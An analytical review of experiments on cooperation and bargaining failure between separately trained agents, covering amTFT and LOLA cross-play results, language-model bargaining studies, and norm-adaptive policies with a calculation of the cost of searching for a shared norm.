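Here *W* is the set of welfare functions used in that game, π*ᵈ* is the outcome when cooperation fails, and max *w* is the highest value of *w* that any pair of policies could reach. A score of 0 means complete failure, and 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the welfare functions.

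Taking the best score over all the norms avoids favouring one of them, but the result doesn't show who got what. In the concert game, always choosing Bach scores 1 because it maximises the sum, and always choosing Stravinsky also scores 1 because it is the best equal outcome, but Player 1 earns twice as much from Bach. A pair in which one agent always gives in can therefore score as well as a pair that shares a norm. Alternating between the concerts, which gives (3, 1.5) and maximises the Nash product, can score as little as 0.9 because the Nash rule isn't in *W*.

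The score also depends on the outcome chosen to represent failure. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the paper's appendix lists the payoffs from mutual defection as −3 each, while an earlier draft lists −2. Mutual cooperation pays −1 each, so if the true payoffs from mutual defection were −2 and the baseline −3, a pair that always defected would score 0.5 instead of 0. Failure would look milder, but the scores of pairs that cooperate would not change.

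### Cooperation survives in two games and fails in two

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, agents from different runs typically cooperated. Every pair of LOLA policies did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This fits the taxonomy's prediction for games with a single salient way to cooperate.

In the two asymmetric games, pairs that used the same welfare function did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play, and pairs that used different ones usually did much worse. The raw payoffs for the concert game appear in the earlier draft, from March 2021, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues. For amTFT(w), they are averages over 40 training runs:

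| Pair | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Utilitarian, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Inequity-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Inequity-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each norm | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Pairs with a shared norm lost at most 3% of their payoff. Pairs with different norms never met, regardless of which player had which norm. This fits a contract game, where two modest choices fail as completely as two ambitious ones.

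The LOLA agents also did much worse with strangers. Over 40 runs, they averaged payoffs of 2.69 and 1.34 in self-play, but only 1.30 and 0.70 in 40 randomly chosen pairings across runs. If every round ends at Bach, at Stravinsky or in failure, these averages are enough to work out how often each happened:

| Outcome | Self-play | Cross-play | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at Bach | 45% | 20% | 22% |
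| Both at Stravinsky | 45% | 25% | 22% |
| Different concerts | 10% | 55% | 56% |

The agents probably clashed in cross-play because different training runs had settled on different arrangements. The cross-play results are close to the mixed equilibrium, but agents randomising as that equilibrium describes would have failed just as often with their training partners, and these agents did not. The draft reports that nearly all the self-play results lay near one of three arrangements: always Bach, always Stravinsky, or alternation between them. If half the runs had chosen each concert, the formula 2*x*(1 − *x*) would give a clash rate of 50%, and some runs failed even in self-play. Forty pairings are too few to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 56%.

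Stastny and colleagues gave the amTFT(w) agents different welfare functions, so those agents' failures are clear cases of normative disagreement. They gave the LOLA agents no welfare functions and grouped them afterwards by the one their results happened to fit. They also note that unmodified LOLA would fail in the symmetric concert game, where all impartial norms lead to the same coin toss. LOLA's failures show that separate runs can result in incompatible agreements by chance, even when the owners don't disagree about fairness.

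### When another norm looks like defection

An amTFT(w) agent detects bad behaviour only by checking whether its partner gained more than it would have by following the agent's own norm. This test works in the ordinary Coin Game, where a player who takes the wrong coin gains by breaking the only sensible rule. In the asymmetric games, the test fails in two different ways.

In the concert game, suppose a utilitarian agent goes to Bach and its partner goes to Stravinsky. The partner earns 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned at Bach. Because the partner has gained nothing, the debit never rises and the agent never punishes. Punishment is the agent's only response, so it goes alone to Bach in every round.

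In the asymmetric Coin Game, a utilitarian agent can detect a violation where its partner sees none. Under the utilitarian policy, both players should always take the Cooperation coin. An inequity-averse partner who gains less from that coin will sometimes take a Disagreement coin to even out the payoffs. The utilitarian agent counts this as a profit from defection. Once the debit is high enough, it punishes the partner by preventing both players from collecting any coins, so both earn nothing. When the punishment ends, the partner still has the same norm and has reason to take another Disagreement coin.

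Stastny and colleagues confirm that amTFT(w) agents classified some of these moves as defection and punished them, although the moves served an impartial welfare function. The harsher form of punishment probably made the mistake more damaging, because an agent that punished by playing selfishly would at least have collected its own Disagreement coins.

### One seating fails and the other works

The amTFT(w) scores in the asymmetric Coin Game differ sharply between the two ways of seating a mismatched pair. If rows stand for player 1 and columns for player 2, as is usual, the cross-play scores for agents with a single norm are:

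| Player 1's norm | Player 2 utilitarian | Player 2 inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The agents have different norms in both the 0.12 cell and the 0.92 cell, but the first pairing almost always fails and the second does better than two utilitarians. Averaging the two seatings, as the usual formula for shared-reward games does, would give 0.52 and make it look as if mismatched agents cooperate about half the time.

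The demand game can explain why the score depends on which player holds which norm. Suppose the Cooperation coin favours player 1. A utilitarian player 1 then expects the larger share, while an inequity-averse player 2 expects compensation. Their combined demands exceed what the game can provide, and the score is 0.12. When they swap norms, player 1 is willing to let player 2 have extra coins, but player 2 doesn't insist on them. Both demands are modest, and the score is 0.92. In the pie example, mismatched owners likewise lost everything in one seating and about 13% of the pie in the other.

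This is an inference, because the paper says that the Cooperation coin benefits one player more but not which one. If the coin favours player 2, the reading is reversed, and 0.12 belongs to the two modest agents.

The first version is more plausible because of the punishment rule. An agent punishes only when its partner gains more than the agent's norm allows. A partner makes such a gain by taking a Disagreement coin against a utilitarian's wishes, but not by declining a coin it was allowed to take. If the coin favoured player 2, the agents would have cooperated almost perfectly in the seating where one has reason to punish, and failed in the seating where there is little reason to.

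But modest agents could also fail by each deferring to the other. One might wait at the Cooperation coin, which both players must reach together, while the other stands aside to let it take the Disagreement coin. Neither would collect anything. The normalised scores can't rule this out. Each player's separate payoff, the number of coins of each kind and the number of rounds spent punishing would show whether it happened, and anyone could collect these data by rerunning the code that Stastny and colleagues released.

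If the inference is right, then of the two asymmetric games, the repeated concert game behaves like a contract game, in which bargaining fails whenever the claims don't match, and the Coin Game behaves more like a demand game, in which bargaining fails only when the claims are excessive. If each owner were equally likely to choose either norm, the average score in the Coin Game would be 0.70, and one of the four combinations would fail severely. In the concert game, two of the four combinations would fail.

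The fourth combination could score high even if the owners were not equally satisfied. If player 2 never takes the extra coins that player 1 would allow, the result is close to the utilitarian outcome, and the agent trained to care about equality gets the larger share.

### Choices that affect the result

In the concert game, utilitarian training sometimes produced agents that went to Stravinsky, the egalitarian outcome, and Stastny and colleagues excluded those agents from their comparison. An owner could apply the same check, since the problem is visible in self-play, but skipping it would add a source of failure that the reported scores omit. If one utilitarian run in five had gone to Stravinsky and stayed in the pool, 32% of pairs in which both agents had utilitarian training would have clashed.

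The labels are even weaker for LOLA in the asymmetric Coin Game. Nearly all of its policies were close to egalitarian, and Stastny and colleagues labelled those slightly nearer the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian". Unsurprisingly, pairs with different labels failed little more often than pairs with the same label. We can learn almost nothing from this result about how LOLA agents with really different norms would fare. Stastny and colleagues also excluded runs in which neither agent learned to pick up coins, and chose training settings that gave the best results in self-play.

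The experiments were also restricted to agents that knew each other's reward functions. Exact LOLA needs the partner's rewards during training, and amTFT(w) also needs them during play to calculate what the partner has gained. Companies may keep this information secret or misstate it, and an agent with a wrong estimate of its partner's rewards could then punish a partner that shares its norm. The inequity-averse function also needs this information because it compares the players' rewards directly. Abel (2026) criticises most methods of this kind for needing constant access to information about other agents and for assuming that all agents face the same incentives.

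Stastny and colleagues chose the norms partly for convenience. They write in their draft that the utilitarian and inequity-averse functions are easy to maximise with standard reinforcement learning, and they don't claim that these functions are especially compelling. Owners might well prefer the Nash rule, whose outcome in the concert game lies between those of the other two. With only two norms, the experiments can show that a disagreement over norms is enough to prevent cooperation, but not how common such disagreements would be.

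### Related tests since 2021

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested separately trained policies against each other in a bargaining game with competing norms, though recent work comes close in several ways.

*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on a game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items. It evaluates them by regret, which is how much a player could gain by changing strategy while the other player's strategy stays the same. Low regret doesn't imply that agents from different training runs are compatible. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, a pair that always meets at Bach and a pair that always meets at Stravinsky both have zero regret, but a player from one pair would fail to meet a player from the other.

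Pricing experiments are the nearest substitute for a bargaining test. Competing sellers can all profit from high prices, but they have to keep them high without an explicit agreement. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Q-learning agents that had learned to do this in training stopped when they met new rivals, and further interaction did not restore the high prices. The agents had adapted too closely to one rival's strategy. Agents limited to a smaller set of strategies kept prices high even with new rivals. Simple policies might help bargaining agents in a similar way, although two agents with simple policies can still demand incompatible shares.

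Differences in design can have the same effect. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) first trained Q-learning agents in pairs and then matched them with a pricing agent based on a language model. Two patient language-model agents took about 195 rounds on average to reach sustained high prices. The mixed pairs did not reach them within 1,000 rounds in any of 20 runs, 10 with a fixed Q-learner and 10 with one that kept learning. Learning after deployment therefore does not guarantee agreement, at least within 1,000 rounds. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) evaluates how agents adapt in a small number of rounds to opponents and costs that they did not encounter in training.

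A more thorough bargaining test could borrow the design of *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), which trained 1,024 pairs of pricing agents and then matched agents from different runs. It also forced one agent to change its price for one period and recorded the response over the next 40 periods, in both original and mixed pairs. The same intervention in a bargaining game could show whether an agent punishes a departure from its norm, ignores it or gives way. In the asymmetric Coin Game, forcing one player to take or decline a single Disagreement coin would directly test the explanation of the 0.12 and 0.92 scores.

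AI coding agents can now also produce separate policies, as an alternative to reinforcement learning. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), they write policies for the cooperative games Hanabi and Yokai in isolated runs. They are told that the policy will play with independently generated partners, and warned against private conventions that work only in self-play. These instructions are enough to define the goal when all players receive the same reward, but in a bargaining game the coding agent would still have to decide how large a share to hold out for.

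## Testing language-model agents

Language models from different companies are trained separately but on overlapping text, so they have more in common than two reinforcement learners from different runs. Two models trained on many accounts of people splitting money evenly may both propose an even split. They are therefore an intermediate case between agents trained together and fully independent ones, because they may share focal points.

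Similarity seems to help when agents want the same thing. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on coordination without messages and found that models from the same family coordinated substantially better. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models appeared to favour copies of themselves, but they cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were likely to match theirs. In a bargaining problem, though, two agents that reason alike may both conclude that the other should give way.

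Owners can also use prompts to change how a language model bargains. Prompts can therefore give two copies of one model different norms, or give two companies' models the same norm.

### Low claims in the demand game

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including a demand game over 100 tokens. Most games last ten rounds, and the players can see all earlier moves. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other and copies of themselves, with five matches per pairing.

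Average claims in cross-play ranged from 32 to 51 of the 100 tokens. Two agents that each claimed 32 every time would leave 36 tokens unclaimed, the same average loss as if they failed to agree in 36% of rounds and divided everything in the rest. Two agents that each claimed 41, the top of the range for Anthropic's models, would leave 18. Unclaimed tokens may therefore be a larger loss than incompatible claims. But two agents that always claimed 51 would get nothing, because their claims would total more than 100.

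These averages do not show how often the agents failed to agree. Suppose two agents each claim 45 on average. If both always claim 45, they never fail. If each claims 30 in half the rounds and 60 in the other half, they get nothing whenever both claim 60. That happens in a quarter of rounds if they choose independently, in half if they always claim 60 at the same time, and never if they take turns claiming it.

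Affonso's analysis also measured how much each model's claims varied within a match, but that wouldn't distinguish the last two cases. The paper gives no failure rate. The public dataset includes the choices from every round, so readers could calculate the rate by counting the rounds in which claims total more than 100.

The nine frontier models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against fixed strategies, once per combination. Their results therefore don't show how they would bargain with each other. This gap also weakens Affonso's conclusion that a model's cooperativeness is unrelated to the size of its claims, because the conclusion relies on claims made in cross-play, which didn't include the Claude models that cooperated about 70% of the time.

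*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested four newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two smaller ones) on a modified demand game, in which they claimed part of a prize of 20 against opponents of varying sophistication. If the claims exceed 20, the player with the lower claim still gets 80% of that claim, so the game tests undercutting rather than bargaining failure. If one player claims 12, the other does better by claiming 11 and getting 8.8 than by claiming the remaining 8. The only exact divisions that remain equilibria in whole numbers are 10–10, 11–9 and 9–11, which leaves the players little to disagree about.

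### Who gives way in Bach or Stravinsky

Bach or Stravinsky is a harder test because the players also fail to coordinate if both give way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Akata and colleagues found models could predict an opponent's move but fail to act on the prediction. They tried to fix this by having the model state its prediction before choosing.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on familiar games. In scenarios structured like Bach or Stravinsky, the models chose the same option only 47% of the time when they couldn't communicate. That is close to the 48% expected in the mixed equilibrium when choosing the same option gives one player a payoff of 3 and the other 2. The models did well in scenarios where the players' preferences didn't conflict.

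Other agents agreed far more often. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) paired four older models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families for 50 rounds of a game in which player A preferred Opera and player B preferred Football. When the models had to name an action without reasoning first, eleven of the twelve pairings of different models settled mostly or entirely on Opera, regardless of which model played as A. This happened even though B's prompt correctly showed that Football would give B a higher payoff.

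This could be a convention that the first player gets their way, or a habit of choosing whatever comes first in the prompt. The prompt listed Opera before Football, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos can't separate the two explanations. Listing Football first without changing the seats would separate them. The difference matters to owners because two companies may agree on which of them is the buyer but list the options in different orders in their prompts.

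The agreement also depended on whether the models reasoned step by step. When they did, player B began to press for Football and coordination generally worsened, although one Qwen model coordinated better with its own copy. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured coordination by "Nash distance", which compares how often each player chose each action with the frequencies in the nearest equilibrium. This measure can be misleading, because in the symmetric concert game two players who alternated perfectly between concerts would score 0.2, while two who randomised as in the mixed equilibrium and missed each other 52% of the time would score a perfect 0. The evidence for agreement is the record of choices, which shows the pairs meeting at the Opera.

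Familiar action names may have helped too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the three larger models cooperated in every round when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, but that pattern disappeared when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos called them Circle and Square. In 48 randomly generated games with those neutral labels, Llama-3-70B never came within 0.1 of an equilibrium, although its copies had coordinated perfectly in the opera game. Most of the random games had a different structure from the opera game, so this comparison doesn't prove that the names Opera and Football mattered.

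In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed several of these aids. They tested 13 models in one-round games with no history or messages, and rotated the action labels so that a preference for the first option would not be mistaken for coordination. They told each agent in the prompt that its partner was another copy of the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for the equilibrium in which symmetric players do worst.

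The two hosted frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly all types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna was weaker in three of them, including Bach or Stravinsky, where it scored between 0.47 and 0.60. Some smaller models did very badly in Bach or Stravinsky, and Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. If the payoffs were 3 and 2, as in the paper's illustration, these scores would mean that copies of GPT-5.6 Luna met 72% to 79% of the time and copies of Gemma 4 e4B only about 6%. These rates are approximate because the actual scores average over games with up to five options.

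A score near −1 would result if both copies used the rule "choose my own favourite", since the same rule would lead them to choose different options. Sinishaw and colleagues similarly suggest that copies tend to duplicate each other's choice when they need to take different roles. Shared reasoning is therefore not enough for agreement in a bargaining problem. The agents also need a rule for which of them gives way, such as "player 1 gets their favourite", and each must apply it according to its own role.

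### Focal points and longer reasoning

Aharon and colleagues compared models with people on questions that had several equally good answers, using earlier experiments with about 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked each model each question 90 times and changed the order of the answers. When asked only to pick an answer, the models chose the same one more often than people did. When asked to coordinate, they roughly matched people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. They did worst on questions where people relied on cultural knowledge.

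Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models from low to medium or high didn't improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often produced a long rationale and then chose the first item in a randomly ordered list. An agent can't coordinate this way with a partner that sees a different order. Asking the models for the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to or above the human level on both sets of questions.

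Those questions involve no conflict of interest, but Aharon and colleagues also used a game that does, the Bargaining Table. Two players see discs on a nine-by-nine board and independently assign each disc to themselves or the other player. Each disc is a small contract game. If the players agree on who gets the disc, that player receives its value. If both claim it or both give it away, each loses 20% of its value.

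GPT-oss played one side, and the other side used recorded choices by university students. The larger GPT-oss model did about as well as a simple cooperative strategy that gives each disc to the nearer player. With the basic prompt, GPT-oss earned an average of 28.2, 28.3 and 29.0 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, while the students' side earned 24.9, 26.8 and 24.6. Extra reasoning again made little difference. These results show that the models can use spatial cues that people also use, but they don't show whether two companies' models would divide the board the same way.

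### What talking changes

Messages could let agents agree on a division before committing to it, but the evidence is mixed. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that the effect of messages in Bach or Stravinsky varied considerably by model and language. In English and Arabic, Llama 4 agents often did slightly better without messages, especially in one-round games.

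A test closer to the demand game comes from traffic research. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), one agent represented autonomous vehicles and another human-driven vehicles. The agents claimed shares of the road under the demand game's rule, but they could exchange messages and had up to five rounds to make their claims compatible. If they failed, the two groups got shares of the road in proportion to their traffic density. Each round of delay reduced the value of the result by 10%.

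The agents reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials, or 69.4%. The rate depended heavily on whether they were prompted to seek a fair division or as much road as possible. Some agents also received information about traffic flow and safe distances. Zhou and colleagues don't give separate rates for the trials in which only the autonomous side sought fairness, but the other results imply that about 85% of those trials ended in agreement.

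| Agents told to seek fairness | With traffic information | Without it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.9% | 29.6% | 31% |
| Human-driven side only | 54.8% | 70.4% | 63% |
| Autonomous side only | – | – | about 85% |
| Both | 99.3% | 100% | over 99% |

In the two middle rows, the agreement rate depends on which side seeks fairness. The traffic information may explain part of the difference. It includes the fact that human drivers need more space to stop safely, which gives a fair-minded agent on their side a reason to claim more than half, and one on the autonomous vehicles' side a reason to give way. Removing the information raised agreement from 54.8% to 70.4% when only the human-driven side sought fairness. But the prompts for the two aggressive agents also differed in wording, which may also have contributed to the difference.

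Talking could also make agreement harder. In every failed negotiation, at least one agent raised its claim after the other criticised its position or pressed it to concede, compared with only 2.7% of successful negotiations. Failed negotiations always lasted five rounds, which gave agents more opportunities to do this and weakens the comparison. Still, in one failed trial, the combined claims rose from 105% of the road to 142%. A bargaining model in which players always learn from failure to ask for less would not predict this increase.

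Gemma3-12B played both sides in all these trials, so the results show how much different instructions can make two copies of the same model disagree. Failure to agree also reduced payoffs less than in the ordinary demand game, because a side that held out to the end still got about 66% of the value of its proportional share. Agents facing a payoff of zero might have conceded more often.

### Failures that come from private information

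In the demand game, both players know how much there is to share. Real negotiators often don't, and may fail to agree even if they follow the same norm. A buyer who would pay up to 60 may claim to be unable to pay more than 45, and a seller who needs 50 may believe the buyer and walk away. People had the same difficulty in the experiments with lottery tickets.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied bargaining of this kind between a seller and a buyer, where only the buyer knew the level of demand. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conducted 9,840 negotiations and reached agreement in 98.9% of them. The main loss came from delay. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium, and because later deals were discounted, the available surplus fell by 21% to 34%. A high agreement rate is also not always good for the agents'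 owners, since the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations.

When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, the division of the surplus depended on which company had made the model. Buyers received 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. If agents treated these shares as fixed demands, a Qwen buyer would claim 70% and an OpenAI seller 60%, and they would fail to agree. With the roles reversed, the OpenAI buyer would claim 40% and the Qwen seller 30%, leaving 30% unclaimed. Since so few negotiations failed, the agents must usually have adjusted over several rounds. But the differences didn't disappear, and the strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' models.

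Revealing preferences is one way to find out how much private information contributes to poor results. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, with or without a ranked summary of what the other side wanted. When both agents had the summary, the sum of their normalised payoffs rose only from 1.096 to 1.148. When only the seller had it, the buyer gained and the seller lost. The seller correctly identified the buyer's priorities in its reasoning, but then accommodated them without asking for enough in return.

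The final terms depended much more on the opening price than on what the agents valued. An opening price can therefore work like a focal point, which may help agents agree but gives an advantage to whoever proposes it.

### When owners ask for more

Agents in these tests agreed for different reasons. In Affonso's demand game, they most likely agreed because their claims were low. Agents that shared a norm of equal division would claim 50, and some averages were far below that. Low claims can't explain agreement in Bach or Stravinsky, where two players fail to meet if both give way. Seats or the order of the options better explain the meetings at the Opera. A shared norm most clearly explains agreement between the driving agents that both sought fairness, but the experimenters wrote that norm into both prompts.

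It is unclear how unequal payoffs would affect this agreement. People used focal points less successfully as payoffs became more unequal. Affonso's versions of Bach or Stravinsky always paid 10 and 7 for a match, and the paper combines their results with those of other coordination games, so the results can't show whether agents follow the same trend. In the traffic experiment, agreement was lowest, at 57.5%, when the two groups of vehicles were equally dense. It was 73.3% when human-driven vehicles were denser and 68.5% when autonomous vehicles were. The agents may have used the visible difference in size to decide which side should get more. This differs from an asymmetric bargaining problem in which reasonable norms favour opposite sides.

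Instructions to press for more are a clearer threat to agreement. Driving agents reached agreement in 69.4% of negotiations overall when half of the agents had aggressive instructions. If 90% of owners gave such instructions independently of one another, the rates in the table imply that only about 39% of negotiations would succeed. An owner may expect an aggressive agent to get better terms, but each owner who uses one makes failure more likely for the others.

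Pressing for more can also lower an agent's own payoff. When Aharon and colleagues gave GPT-oss a greedy prompt in the Bargaining Table, the larger model's average payoff fell from 28.53 to 27.32 and the smaller model's fell from 28.47 to 25.25. The models played against students' recorded choices, which couldn't change in response, so the losses came from the models' own choices.

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, found a related failure among three agents. Each represented a group and was told to maximize that group's payoff. One agent asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, another chose a single plan to propose, and all three had to approve it. Two of the four available plans benefited everyone, but the proposer chose one of them in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose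 to 31, about what random choice would produce. The voters approved every plan that helped all three groups, and the representative of the losing group rejected every other plan. Bargaining therefore failed when the proposer chose a plan that didn't benefit everyone, which the demand game doesn't model because it has no separate proposer.

Ali's November experiment used Qwen3-Next-80B. The newest frontier models in these tests are GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and each played only against copies of itself. No published study appears to have paired flagship models released since then in a demand game or in Bach or Stravinsky. Such a test would need to pair models from different companies, vary the seats independently of the order of the options, and include prompts that ask each agent to press for more.

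## Building a policy that can switch norms

When a utilitarian amTFT(w) agent met an inequity-averse one in the repeated concert game, they went to different concerts in every round. Each agent had one norm and could only follow it or punish. Stastny and colleagues therefore propose agents that can act on several norms, so that an agent can try another norm if its first choice fails.

### Norms and norm-adaptive policies

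They define a norm for a two-player game as

*N* = (Π₁ᴺ, Π₂ᴺ, *p*₁, *p*₂, Π₁ᵖ, Π₂ᵖ).

Πᵢᴺ is the set of policies with which player *i* complies with the norm, and Πᵢᵖ is a set of punishment policies. The function *p*ᵢ takes player *i*'s observations so far and returns True if a deviation requires punishment, and False otherwise. A policy is compatible with the norm if, after every possible history, it acts as a complying policy would when *p*ᵢ is False and as a punishment policy would when *p*ᵢ is True.

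The asymmetric concert game is a simple example, with payoffs of (4, 1) if both players go to Bach, (2, 2) if both go to Stravinsky, and (0, 0) if they mismatch. Under one norm, each player always goes to Bach, even if the other deviates. No harsher punishment is necessary, since a player who goes to Stravinsky alone already gets 0. A second norm is the same, but with Stravinsky in place of Bach. An agent that follows the first norm goes to Bach whether *p*ᵢ is True or False, so it can't get out of a mismatch.

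The definition covers more than the choice of a welfare function. Two owners might both want the largest total payoff but punish deviations differently, or make different assumptions about facts that neither agent can observe. The experiments, however, vary only the welfare function.

A norm-adaptive policy needs a set of at least two norms and a function *N*ᵢ that assigns one of them to every history player *i* might observe. The function must be surjective, so each norm applies after at least one history. The policy is norm-adaptive if, after every history *h*, it does what some policy compatible with *N*ᵢ(*h*) would do.

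In the concert game, a policy of going to Bach in the first round and then copying the partner's previous choice is norm-adaptive, because it follows the Bach norm after some histories and the Stravinsky norm after others. If player 1 uses this policy against a partner that always goes to Stravinsky, player 1 earns nothing in the first round and 2 in every later round, whereas always going to Bach would earn nothing in any round.

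However, the definition of norm-adaptive is permissive enough to include an agent that goes to Bach in odd rounds and to Stravinsky in even ones, whatever its partner does. Half the time, this agent would miss a partner that follows either fixed norm. The definition only describes what a policy can do, so a designer still has to decide when it should switch.

### Checking the norm before punishing

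Stastny and colleagues built a norm-adaptive agent, amTFT(W), by replacing the single welfare function of amTFT(w) with a set *W* of acceptable ones. It works as follows:

1. Choose a welfare function *w* from *W*, either at random or in order of preference, and start cooperating according to *w*.
2. Check whether the partner is merely cooperating according to another acceptable welfare function. If so, draw a new *w* from *W*.
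3. If not, check whether the partner is defecting. If it is, punish it as amTFT(w) would.

An agent that has a cooperative policy for every function in *W* could make the second check by comparing the partner's move with the one each policy prescribes. In the concert game, a single move is enough to distinguish the utilitarian and egalitarian norms. This is harder in the asymmetric Coin Game because both norms often prescribe taking the Cooperation coin, so the agent may learn nothing until the partner takes a Disagreement coin.

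The order of the checks matters in the Coin Game. Suppose the agent is currently utilitarian and its partner takes a Disagreement coin. If the agent checked for defection first, it would punish this move, as amTFT(w) does. An adaptive partner would see that the punishment fits neither norm and might punish in return.

Because the agent checks norms first, it can recognise the move as one that an inequity-averse player would make, and draw again instead of punishing. If it draws the utilitarian function a second time, the next Disagreement coin leads to another draw, still without punishment. The drawback is that a greedy partner also escapes punishment whenever its moves fit some norm in *W*.

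In the concert game, the order makes no difference, because a mismatch never counts as defection. The norm check still helps, because it gives the agent a way to respond to a mismatch.

Stastny and colleagues kept the design simple because they wanted only to illustrate the benefit of adapting. The owner supplies a finite list of welfare functions, and a hard-coded procedure switches between them, so the agent can't propose a principle that isn't on the list. They suggest that future agents might deliberate together about which axioms a solution should satisfy. Such agents might also settle disagreements about beliefs, which a list of welfare functions can't express.

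### How much a second norm helps

In the concert game, Stastny and colleagues paired agents with various sets of norms and had each agent draw uniformly from its set. Coordination failed only when the two sets had no norm in common, so it was enough for one agent to have both norms, even if its partner had only one.

The benefit is more uneven in the asymmetric Coin Game. The table gives normalised scores, where 1 is the best possible result and 0 is complete failure.

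| Player 1's norms | Player 2 utilitarian | Player 2 inequity-averse | Player 2 has both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the one pair that was failing. Its score rises from 0.12 to 0.69 if player 2 adds the second norm, and to 0.91 if player 1 does. The other three fixed pairs already cooperated well, and their scores change by between −0.13 and +0.03 when one player adds a norm.

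If owners with a single norm are equally likely to choose either, the average score is 0.70 when neither agent adapts. It rises to 0.82 when only player 2 adapts, 0.88 when only player 1 does and 0.91 when both do. Having one agent that adapts therefore brings most of the benefit, and the gain is larger when that agent is player 1.

Punishment may explain the difference between the seats. If the Cooperation coin favours player 1, as the fixed-norm scores suggest, a flexible player 2 will sometimes try the inequity-averse norm and take Disagreement coins. A fixed utilitarian player 1 punishes this, whereas a flexible player 1 checks for other norms first and has no reason to punish an inequity-averse partner.

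The same explanation fits the largest drop in the table, from 0.82 for two utilitarian agents to 0.69 when player 2 can also act on the inequity-averse norm. This drop is equivalent to losing about 16 moves in a 100-move episode.

This drop also casts doubt on a claim by Stastny and colleagues that replacing amTFT(w) with amTFT(W) is a weak Pareto improvement whenever *w* is in *W*, meaning that neither player should do worse. An agent that draws its first norm at random will sometimes start with the wrong one, even if its partner shares its old norm, and the resulting mismatch lowers at least one player's payoff. The scores come without margins of error, so the smaller declines may be noise, but the loss from searching is real and can be calculated.

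### The cost of searching

Suppose two agents accept the same *n* norms, each norm leads to a different outcome, and both get nothing if they choose different norms. In each round, each agent independently picks a norm uniformly at random, and they stop picking once they match. The chance of a match is 1/*n* per round, so they get nothing for *n* − 1 rounds on average before they match.

How much this matters depends on the discount factor, which measures how much a reward counts if it comes one round later. Stastny and colleagues mostly use 0.96. Let *V* be the share of the full value that two unmatched agents can expect. They either match now and lose nothing more, or earn 0 in this round and face the same situation in the next:

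*V* = 1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × 0.96*V*

Solving for *V* gives 1/(1 + 0.04(*n* − 1)). The last column of the table repeats the calculation for more patient owners.

| Norms that both agents accept | Average rounds lost | Value lost at 0.96 | Value lost at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 4 | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 26% | 8.3% |

With two norms, the agents lose much less by searching for a shared norm than by never coordinating. In the concert game, they are equally likely to settle on Bach or Stravinsky, so they can expect 2.88 and 1.44 per round after subtracting the loss from searching. This is close to the 3 and 1.5 they would get from the Nash rule's fair coin flip, even though neither agent has the Nash rule on its list.

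Agents with long lists of norms may fail to match, especially in short encounters. The matrix games in the experiments lasted 20 rounds per episode. Two agents drawing from ten norms would have a 12% chance of never matching in that time.

Lists that only partly overlap also slow the search. If one agent accepts norms A and B and the other accepts B and C, they match only when both draw B, which happens a quarter of the time. They lose three rounds on average, or about 11% of the value. An owner who adds a norm the other side will never accept delays agreement without making it more likely.

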